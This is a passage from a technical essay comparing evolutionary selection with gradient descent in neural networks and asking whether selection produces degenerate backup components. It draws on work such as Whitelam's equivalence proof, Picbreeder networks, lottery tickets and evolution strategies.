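| +0.05, −0.02 | 0.15, −0.02 | 0.13 | Yes |
| −0.04, +0.01 | 0.11, −0.01 | 0.10 | No |
| +0.02, +0.03 | 0.17, 0.01 | 0.18 | Yes |

On the first attempt, the program keeps a harmful change to w2 because a larger, helpful change to w1 came with it. On the second, it throws away a helpful change to w2. Gradient descent would make neither mistake. The sum still climbs towards 1 because the program keeps only combinations that help overall.

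The two methods behave differently once the sum reaches 1. Gradient descent stops. The gap between the weights is still 0.1, as it was at the start, because their slopes are equal on every training example. A mutation, however, can raise w1 and lower w2 by the same amount without affecting the loss. If the program also tolerates slightly harmful mutations, the weights can drift to (0.9, 0.1) or even (1.2, −0.2).

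No one could tell from the finished weights alone which method had produced them. Mutation can end at (0.55, 0.45), and gradient descent ends at (0.9, 0.1) if it starts from (0.8, 0). A load shared between two parts therefore does not show that selection produced the weights.

It isn't self-repair either. Setting w1 to zero in the network with weights (0.55, 0.45) leaves 0.45 of the output. The drop of 0.55 is exactly w1's direct effect, because w2's contribution does not change. The two weights also do the same thing to the same input, so their overlap is redundancy at most.

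### Random mutations that follow the slope

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) showed that randomly changing a neural network's weights and keeping only the changes that improve its performance amounts on average to gradient descent, as long as each change is small. This is the best reason to treat selection and gradient descent as the same process.

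Their method trains a single network. Each step mutates the network by adding an independent random number, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to every weight. The method always keeps a mutation that doesn't raise the loss, and it keeps one that raises the loss by D with probability e^(−βD), where β sets how strict the rule is.

The method never calculates a slope, yet slopes determine the average result. For a finite β, the derivation runs roughly as follows:

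1. If the mutations are small, the change in the loss is close to a sum over all the weights, in which each weight adds its mutation times its slope.
2. Every mutation has an equally likely opposite. If the method kept both, they would cancel on average.
3. One of the pair lowers the loss, and the method always keeps it. The other raises the loss by D, and the method rejects it with a probability of about βD. The rejections leave a small average movement downhill.
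4. D depends on the mutations to all the weights. But these are independent, so the effects of the other weights average out, and each weight moves in proportion to its own slope.

The result is

average change in a weight = −(βσ²/2) × slope

which is the rule for gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2. If the method rejects every harmful mutation, the average change still points downhill, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

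Whitelam and colleagues checked this by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. In a network with 90 weights, each weight's average over 1,000 mutation runs stayed close to its value under gradient descent, though the largest weights differed somewhat. In a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, the average of 100 mutation runs was almost the same network that gradient descent produced.

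So selection does assign credit to individual weights, but only statistically. A single trial confounds the weights' effects, as in the table. Over many trials, though, each weight's mutations occur alongside many different mutations elsewhere, so its own effect becomes distinguishable. Similarly, in sexual species, a gene occurs in many bodies with different combinations of other genes.

Whitelam and colleagues' proof supports the claim that gradient descent is a kind of selection, but it damages the argument that selection produces degeneracy. If selection can assign credit on average, then the premise that made degeneracy seem inevitable is too strong, and a defender who relies on the proof needs another reason to expect overlap. If selection can't do this, then gradient descent differs from it in the respect that Edelman and Gally's argument depends on.

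### What the average leaves out

The equivalence applies to the average of many runs, whereas a backup exists in one particular network. In the example with two weights, suppose σ is 0.001 and β is 100. At the start, both slopes are −0.9, so each weight rises by an average of 0.000045 per step. The random part of a step is typically more than 20 times as large. Once the sum of the weights settles near 1, the average change is about zero, but the random part continues. Over a million steps, it would typically move w1 by about 0.7 along the line of good solutions. The average over many runs would stay near (0.55, 0.45) even if hardly any single run ended there.

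Whitelam and colleagues saw a similar contrast in a larger network. When their rule accepted some harmful mutations, individual runs looked little like gradient descent, although the average of 1,000 runs followed it. Ablating a network from one of these runs could give quite a different result from ablating the network trained by gradient descent.

The random part also makes selection slow in large networks. When the method rejects every harmful mutation, the average move downhill has a length of about 0.4σ, while a typical mutation of N weights has a length of σ × √N. The average downhill move is therefore about 1/200 of the length of a typical mutation in the network with 7,489 weights, and would be about 1/80,000 in a network with a billion. Backpropagation finds the downhill direction in a single pass, so a network can learn far more from one trial with it than with selection, even if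 the average direction is the same.

Whitelam and colleagues proved their result for one network whose connections stay in place. They state that schemes in which networks in a population exchange information, or gain and lose connections, do not correspond to simple gradient descent. Large mutations do not either, although a network can still learn from them. These exclusions cover much of what biologists mean by evolution, including recombination and gene duplication, which is a large change in structure and the first step in Whitacre's route to degeneracy. We therefore learn little from the equivalence about the biological process that is one of the better explanations of degenerate genes.

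The mathematics isn't specific to biology either. Whitelam and colleagues adapted it from 1990s work on particles. The same equation describes a particle that drifts downhill while molecules jostle it, and few people would call that evolution by natural selection.

### Is Edelman's own theory about selection?

Critics have questioned whether even Edelman's theory of the brain describes selection. If it doesn't, gradient descent probably doesn't either. *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function* (Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands, 2012) quotes Crick's 1989 attack on the theory. In the quoted passages, Crick accepted that strengthening a connection could count as selection, by analogy with the multiplication of cells in the immune system, but objected that this would describe "almost all theories of neural nets". He doubted that Edelman had shown selection at the level of whole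 groups of neurons, and suggested calling the process "group formation" instead. These passages don't include the complaint often associated with Crick's attack, that groups of neurons don't replicate.

Crick's point applies directly to artificial networks. If any process that strengthens useful connections counts as selection, then gradient descent does too, but only because that definition is too broad to exclude anything.

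The objection about replication comes from Fernando and colleagues themselves. They distinguish two meanings of selection, one of which, from the biologist John Maynard Smith, requires units that multiply, pass on their characteristics and vary. Groups of neurons do not meet this definition because they do not copy themselves, so Fernando and colleagues conclude that "neural Darwinism" is the wrong name for the theory. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* adds that the theory, as first presented, has only one round of variation and selection, whereas evolution has many.

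Edelman had answered his critics in 1993 by saying that they misunderstood selection. Evolution works by differential reproduction, but in his theory experience works by "differential amplification" of populations of synapses. That is a consistent position, and it fits the broader meaning of selection that Fernando and colleagues take from the geneticist George Price. Price's equation splits the change in an average trait into two parts:

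change in the average = effect of some variants gaining weight over others + effect of the variants themselves changing

Fernando and colleagues note that the second part can include changes imposed from outside by instruction. As an invented example, suppose two attention heads copy the right name on 20% and 60% of sentences:

| | Head A copies | Head B copies | Strength of A and B | Weighted average |
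|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 60% | 1 and 1 | 40% |
| After amplifying B | 20% | 60% | 1 and 3 | 50% |
| After changing both heads | 30% | 70% | 1 and 1 | 50% |

Amplifying head B and changing what both heads do improve the average by the same amount, but only the first is selection in Price's sense. Real training can combine the two, as it did when backup head 10.10 in GPT-2 small became a name mover.

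Researchers could therefore use the equation to replace a dispute about words with a measurement. They could take saved copies of a model from different stages of training and estimate how much of its improvement came from amplifying heads and how much from altering them. Fernando and colleagues noted in 2012 that nobody had done this even for simulated groups of neurons, and no one seems to have done it for a language model. The answer would depend on the unit, though. If the unit is a single weight, every change looks like amplification, because only the weight's strength can change.

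Replication affects how well a system can search. Fernando and colleagues compared search methods on a robot that had to approach a white triangle and ignore a rectangle under changing light. Out of a maximum score of 1, the best method that copied successful controllers averaged 1.00. The same method without copying averaged 0.38, though it also gave more trials to the better controllers. Independent searchers averaged 0.15 or less. These scores measure success at a hard task, not degeneracy.

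Fernando and colleagues argue that without copying, the search in Edelman's theory and similar ones seems to amount to stochastic gradient ascent, which means climbing a slope with random steps. Their example is a synapse, proposed by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, that releases its signal at random. A reward after a release makes the synapse more likely to release, and a reward after a failure to release makes it less likely. The synapse needs only the overall reward, yet on average its chance of releasing shifts in the direction that increases reward.

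Edelman's theory may therefore be closer to gradient descent than to evolution. He would probably have resisted the comparison, since he rejected any external measure of error. But the built-in "values" of his simulated creature gave its synapses a crude, shared signal much like Seung's reward.

### Strengthened instead of something else

In *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, the philosopher Justin Garson (2012) argues that a synapse is selected only if it gains or survives *over* others in the same population, whose members affect one another's chances of persisting. It isn't enough for the synapse to grow stronger because it is useful. If the brain simply builds or strengthens connections in response to activity, Garson calls the process construction.

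Experiments on kittens show the difference. Normally about 80% of the cells in a kitten's visual cortex respond to both eyes. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one of a kitten's eyes closed for the first months of life, nearly all the cells came to respond only to the open eye. The closed eye lost its connections because the open eye was active. Disuse alone doesn't explain the loss, because kittens raised in complete darkness kept roughly the normal number of cells that respond to both eyes.

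By this standard, the network with two weights shows competition but no selection. Trained alone, w2 would reach 1, but alongside w1 it reaches only 0.45, because w1 removes part of the error that w2 would otherwise have corrected. However, both weights increase by the same amount, so neither is selected over the other.

A network with more layers can produce winners. Suppose the signal can take two paths, each with two equal weights in a row, and call the product of those weights the path's strength. The slope for each weight is then proportional to the other weight in its path, so a strong path grows faster than a weak one, as a large population has more births than a small one:

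growth of a path = 2 × error × usefulness × strength

A path's usefulness is how much it adds to the output per unit of strength. Both paths start with a strength of 0.01, but one has a usefulness of 1 and the other 0.5. Training with small steps brings their strengths to about 0.95 and 0.10, respectively. This meets the definition of selectionist learning, because the variants existed first and experience amplified the one that worked better. But an error signal specified every change, so it also meets the definition of instruction, even though the two categories are clearly distinct for antibodies.

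This competition reduces the overlap between the paths. After training, the weaker path supplies only about 5% of the output. If each path had a single weight that started at 0.01, the weaker path would supply about 20%. The version of gradient descent that looks more like selection therefore leaves less of a backup, whereas Edelman and Gally would lead us to expect more. This result may not hold for real networks, which have many tasks and paths, but it shows that amplifying the best variants need not preserve the others.

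### A repertoire of lottery tickets

Selectionist learning also needs a repertoire, and a network's random starting weights might provide one. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that could learn the task about as well on its own, because its starting weights happen to suit the task. They called this smaller network a winning ticket.

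To find winning tickets, Frankle and Carbin trained a network, deleted the smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. In several image-recognition networks, tickets with less than 10% to 20% of the weights matched the full network's accuracy. When the same small networks were given new random weights, they learned more slowly and less well. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that ordinary training finds a subset of weights with good starting values, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more tickets. If they are right, training resembles choosing among subnetworks that are already there more than shaping one to fit the task.

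Later work made the repertoire look less complete. Zhuang Liu, Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that with a well-chosen step size, the original starting weights gave no advantage over new random ones. Frankle, Carbin and others found that in larger networks, resetting the weights to their starting values did not work, but resetting them to their values from between 0.1% and 7% of the way through training did. In those networks, the useful variants apparently did not exist until gradient descent had made some changes to the weights.

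Frankle and Carbin also checked whether the winning weights started close to their final values, and found that they moved further during training than the other weights did. This makes them an odd example of selection among ready-made parts. The starting weights may determine which parts learn the task, but much of what those parts finally do comes from how training changes them.

A winning ticket also doesn't show that a network has backups. The procedure finds one small network that can learn the task and deletes everything else, without testing whether the deleted weights contained another network that could have learned it too.

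A network can, however, learn by selection from a fixed repertoire. In 2020 Vivek Ramanujan, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues took a large image-recognition network with random weights and chose which connections to keep, without changing any of the weights. The connections they kept formed a network that classified images as accurately as a well-known, slightly larger trained network. This is selection as pure as the immune system's, since every variant existed beforehand and none changed. But to choose the connections, the researchers gave each one a score and adjusted the scores by gradient descent. A network can therefore learn entirely by selection while gradient descent assigns credit to each connection separately, and Edelman and Gally's argument for degeneracy would not apply to it.

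## Do evolved networks and gradient-trained networks differ in degeneracy?

The most direct way to test whether selection affects a network's internal structure is to produce the same behaviour by selection and by gradient descent, then compare the resulting networks' internal structures. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) came close to this with networks that each draw a single picture.

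The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents, and the site produced the next generation by mutating and crossing the small neural networks that drew them. Visitors could publish an image for others to breed from. Visitors didn't need a goal, so someone who started with an egg might end up with a teapot.

Each network takes the position of one pixel and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel draws the picture. Researchers can also record the activity of any neuron inside the network at every pixel, which gives them an image of everything that neuron does. They can't get such a complete record for a part of a language model.

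### The same skull drawn in two ways

Kumar and colleagues took three Picbreeder images (a skull, a butterfly and an apple) and trained new networks to reproduce them by gradient descent. For a fair comparison, the evolved and gradient-trained networks needed the same architecture. Picbreeder's algorithm, NEAT, mutates the wiring as well as the weights, and had produced irregular networks in which some connections skipped several layers. When Kumar and colleagues gave the skull network's original wiring random weights and trained it, all three attempts got stuck on poor pictures.

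They therefore converted each evolved network into a conventional layered one that performs exactly the same calculation. They sorted the neurons into layers in the order they are calculated, and where a connection skipped layers, they added neurons that passed the value along unchanged. They then gave this layout new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps on all 65,536 pixels. The evolved solution was one of the weight settings that gradient descent could have reached.

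The evolved and trained networks produce skulls that look the same, but their internal patterns differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network has 12 layers of irregular patches, and the left and right sides match only in the final output.

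Kumar and colleagues also swept individual weights, gradually changing each one and redrawing the picture at every step. In the evolved skull network, one weight controlled how wide the mouth opened and another produced a wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Sweeps of the gradient-trained networks mostly smeared the picture and broke its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues selected the published examples, but they tried to show both kinds of network at their best and released all the sweeps.

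Inspecting single neurons could miss some organisation in the trained networks, so Kumar and colleagues also redescribed each layer by its main directions of variation and varied groups of weights in random directions. The trained skull network then looked slightly more organised, but still far less so than the evolved one. Networks with a more standard type of neuron gave the same result.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks fractured and entangled. A network is fractured if it handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if mechanisms for unrelated things interfere with one another.

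### Does fracture amount to degeneracy?

Kumar and colleagues describe fracture as "different mechanisms for achieving the same function", which sounds much like Edelman and Gally's definition of degeneracy. If it is the same thing, their result is the reverse of what we would expect if degeneracy were a simple sign of selection. Picbreeder met the main condition of Edelman and Gally's argument, because visitors saw only finished images and so could not reward or punish particular neurons. Yet the networks they bred mostly used one mechanism per concept.

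But mechanisms that do the same kind of job can't necessarily replace one another. If each wing of a building has its own pump and no pipe connects the wings, a wing goes dry when its pump fails. Similarly, suppose a network has to draw two eyes, each at a distance of 3 from the centre line. It could measure the distance from the line and use one unit to draw an eye wherever that distance is 3. It could also have a separate unit for each eye, in which case losing one unit would remove an eye that the other unit couldn't replace.

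| Network | Intact | After removing one eye-drawing unit |
|---|---|---|
| One shared unit | Both eyes | No eyes |
| A different unit for each eye | Both eyes | One eye |
| Different units, each able to draw both eyes | Both eyes | Both eyes |

The network in the second row is fractured, and it loses less than the first because the damage stays on one side. Only the third network is degenerate. Kumar and colleagues used activity patterns and weight sweeps rather than ablations, so their evidence can't distinguish the second kind of network from the third.

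Kumar and colleagues give an example from language models which suggests that fractured mechanisms may be poor backups. Asked for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, GPT-3 answered correctly in all three trials. Asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time instead of 9. If GPT-3 did have separate ways of adding, the one that worked for stationery did not correct its answer about poultry. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but they point out that it might have learned a single method or merely covered more cases.

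Whitacre claims that degeneracy makes systems evolvable. In the sweeps, the evolved pictures could change in orderly ways because a single mechanism controlled each feature, so reuse seems to be another way to make systems adaptable. However, NEAT's mutations add neurons and connections or change weights, but don't copy working parts, so these networks could not have become degenerate through the divergence of duplicated genes, as Whitacre proposed.

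### The target and the route to it

Picbreeder differs from gradient descent in more than its use of selection. It had no fixed target, whereas the trained networks had to match one exact picture. Kumar and colleagues warn that evolution towards a single fixed objective may fracture networks too. They cite a 2011 experiment by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley, who used NEAT to evolve networks towards existing Picbreeder images with no people choosing:

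| | No fixed target | One fixed picture |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Picbreeder: compact, orderly networks | Woolley and Stanley: many more neurons and connections |
| Gradient descent | No established method | Kumar and colleagues: fractured networks |

Extra neurons are only weak evidence of fracture, but the upper row suggests that the target matters even when the algorithm stays the same. Nobody can yet make the same comparison for gradient descent, because one cell is empty.

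The choice of pictures also favoured the evolved networks. Each target was whatever picture an evolved network happened to produce, so evolution had already found a compact solution. Gradient descent had to reproduce a picture that came from another process.

The route evolution took to the skull may also matter. Symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything looked like a skull, and later images inherited it. People also like symmetry, so they may have selected for orderly networks without knowing it. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder in which AI models choose the images. Comparing those networks' internal structure with that of the originals would help show how much depends on human taste. Researchers could also train a network by gradient descent on each of the skull's ancestors in turn, so that it followed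 the same route without selection.

Two follow-ups have shown that gradient descent doesn't have to produce such disorder. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network in its layered form and retrained the weights from random values. With suitable training settings, many of the neurons came out symmetrical. They also pruned fully connected trained networks by repeatedly removing one of any two neurons in a layer with nearly the same activity pattern, retraining after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical patterns, which other pruning methods did not produce at the same size. The best number of layers varied from picture to picture.

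The wiring is therefore another confound. The pruning result also suggests that the trained networks contained many nearly identical neurons, which is redundancy rather than degeneracy. It doesn't show that these neurons were backups for one another, because retraining could have changed the functions of the neurons that remained.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, left the architecture alone and changed the loss. Two of them had worked on the original study, and they first reproduced its result for the butterfly. They then added a second network that tried to compress the activity patterns of the first and rebuild them:

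loss = error in the picture + λ × error in rebuilding the patterns

λ sets the weight of the second term. Irregular patterns are hard to rebuild from a summary of a few numbers, so this term penalized them during gradient descent. In the successful runs the neurons were much more symmetrical, though the outcome depended on the random starting weights. One version produced many neurons with nearly identical patterns. Reducing fracture can therefore increase redundancy, so comparing evolved and trained networks requires measuring the two separately.

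### Does selection make networks robust to noise?

Evolution strategies are a family of methods that resemble selection more closely than gradient descent does, but can train the same networks. The version that Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, studied makes many copies of the current network, adds random noise to their weights and tests each copy. It then moves the current weights in the direction of the noise that did well. Small random mutations follow the gradient on average, as Whitelam and colleagues proved for a related method, but with larger ones the goal itself changes. The method maximises the average reward of the noisy copies rather than the reward of the network at their centre. With invented numbers:

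| | Reward of the exact weights | Average reward after adding noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 10 | 4 |
| Network B | 8 | 7 |

A method that climbs the reward itself prefers A, while an evolution strategy prefers B.

Lehman and colleagues tested this on a simulated humanoid that had to learn to walk. The controller was a network with about 167,000 weights, and they trained it in three ways. One was an evolution strategy. Another was TRPO, a reinforcement learning method that follows gradients. The third was a genetic algorithm, which kept the best 5% of about 12,500 networks in each generation and mutated them. They took ten networks from each method, all with similar rewards, and made 1,000 noisy versions of each:

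robustness = median reward of the noisy versions ÷ reward of the original

A score of 0.5 means a typical noisy version does half as well as the original. The evolution strategy's networks scored highest, followed by the gradient-trained ones and then the genetic algorithm's. The genetic algorithm had trained with mutations about nine times smaller, because larger ones destabilised it. Its networks still scored below the gradient-trained ones when tested with noise that small.

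The method most like natural selection, in which the best networks survive and are copied, produced the least robust networks. The evolution strategy did well because it directly rewards tolerance of noise, which selection in general does not do.

The advantage might also shrink in some settings. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that as networks grow, evolution strategies become equivalent to estimating slopes by nudging the weights. But the estimate matches the true slope only if the nudges are small, and tiny noise in each weight adds up. With 167,000 weights and the noise of 0.02 that Lehman and colleagues used, the total nudge has a length of about 0.02 × √167,000, or 8.

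None of this measures degeneracy, because a network can be very robust to noise and still have no backup. Suppose a network answers "yes" when a weight of 1 times an input of 1 exceeds 0.5. Noise of 0.02 will practically never change the answer, but deleting the weight always will. Conversely, Braun and colleagues found that duplicating neurons, which adds backups, made networks more sensitive to noise in the weights.

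### Evolution strategies in language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters, though many researchers had believed such models were too large for the method. They proposed it as an alternative to reinforcement learning. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes the method much as Lehman and colleagues did, as adjusting a distribution of weight settings rather than a single setting. If the noise added to the weights is large enough, fine-tuning with evolution strategies might therefore favour noise-tolerant language models too.

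Evolution strategies can also handle goals that backpropagation can't. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses them to optimize the match between a model's answer to a question and its separate answer about whether it knows. The score depends on two independent prompts, and standard backpropagation cannot calculate a gradient across both. The paper stresses that variation comes before reward-based selection, which fits the definition of selectionist learning. But the next model is a weighted average of the variations, so no single variant survives the way a successful antibody-producing cell does.

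The argument for these methods is that they improve a model's performance, and no one seems to have compared the backup heads of a model tuned this way with those of the same model tuned by gradient descent. Both versions would start with the same backup heads, because fine-tuning begins with a model that gradient descent has already trained. The comparison could therefore show which method preserves those heads better, but not whether selection would have produced them.

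GPT-2 small would be a good model to start with. When Chhabra and colleagues continued its training by gradient descent, the backup head 10.10 turned into a name mover. Repeating the training with an evolution strategy, on the same sentences and to the same loss, would show whether selection on the whole model's score leaves such a head as a backup.

### Networks that nobody improved

Even a fair comparison between evolution and gradient descent needs a baseline, because if both produced backups, the reason might be that most networks able to do the task have them. Researchers can test this by drawing networks at random and keeping only those that already fit the data. This is selection only in the sense that it discards failures, since nothing is inherited or improved. The remaining networks show what solutions to the task usually look like.

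Chris Mingard and colleagues used this idea in a 2021 paper, *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*. They estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would produce each possible set of answers on new data, and compared this with how often gradient descent did. The two probabilities were strongly correlated. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues guessed weights at random until a network fitted a small set of images. These networks did about as well on new images as gradient-trained ones.

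Both results suggest that much of what a trained network does comes from the architecture and the data, and less from gradient descent. But both results are about the networks' outputs, and the two skulls show that networks with the same outputs can differ greatly inside. A random network and a trained one might agree on every image even if only one of them had parts that could take over when others were damaged.

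Do and colleagues come closer to the internal question. They define the share of all low-loss weight settings in which the network builds its answer from a few separate, reusable parts, and argue that this share falls steeply as networks become wider. Their theory is shaky, because it predicts that the share should approach 1 at the best width and depth, but their own calculation for a task with three parts gives 0.0026. They also tested the theory by counting how often trained networks had this structure, so their counts reflect which solutions gradient descent tends to find as well as the share of solutions.

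Random sampling also quickly becomes hopeless as the number of examples grows. If each random network had an even chance of being right on each yes-or-no example, about one in 1,000 would fit 10 examples and one in a trillion would fit 40. Real networks are biased toward simple patterns, which can improve the odds, but nobody could find a language model this way.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

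A decisive test would use the same architecture and task for every network and vary only the process that finds the weights. The task would have to be small enough for random sampling, such as the logical functions that Méloux and colleagues used. The target would stay fixed from the beginning, with no dropout, weight decay or human selection. Each process would stop at the same loss, since a network that trained for longer might have stronger backups for that reason alone.

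The evolutionary arm should include more than one kind of selection, because the genetic algorithm and the evolution strategy gave such different results. In one version, mutations should also be able to overwrite one part of the network with a copy of another, so that duplicated parts could diverge without changing the network's size.

Researchers would then run the same ablations on every network. They could look for backups as Gong and colleagues did in GPT-2 small, by checking whether removing two parts together does more damage than the two separate removals combined. Where it does, they would give both parts the same unfamiliar inputs. The parts would count as copies if they still behaved alike and as degenerate if they didn't.

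Each process would need to produce perhaps a hundred networks, because a backup belongs to a particular network and an average can hide it. These are some possible results, with invented figures for the share of networks that contain a degenerate pair:

| Random sampling | Gradient descent | Evolution | Most natural explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Most solutions to the task have backups |
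| 10% | 10% | 50% | Selection adds backups and gradient descent does not |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | Gradual improvement adds backups, by either method |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | Gradient descent adds backups and selection does not |

Only the second row would give Edelman and Gally the signature they wanted, and it would count against a selectionist account of gradient descent. The third row would fit a selectionist account of language models better, but it wouldn't show whether gradient descent and evolution both work by selection or merely both improve in small steps.
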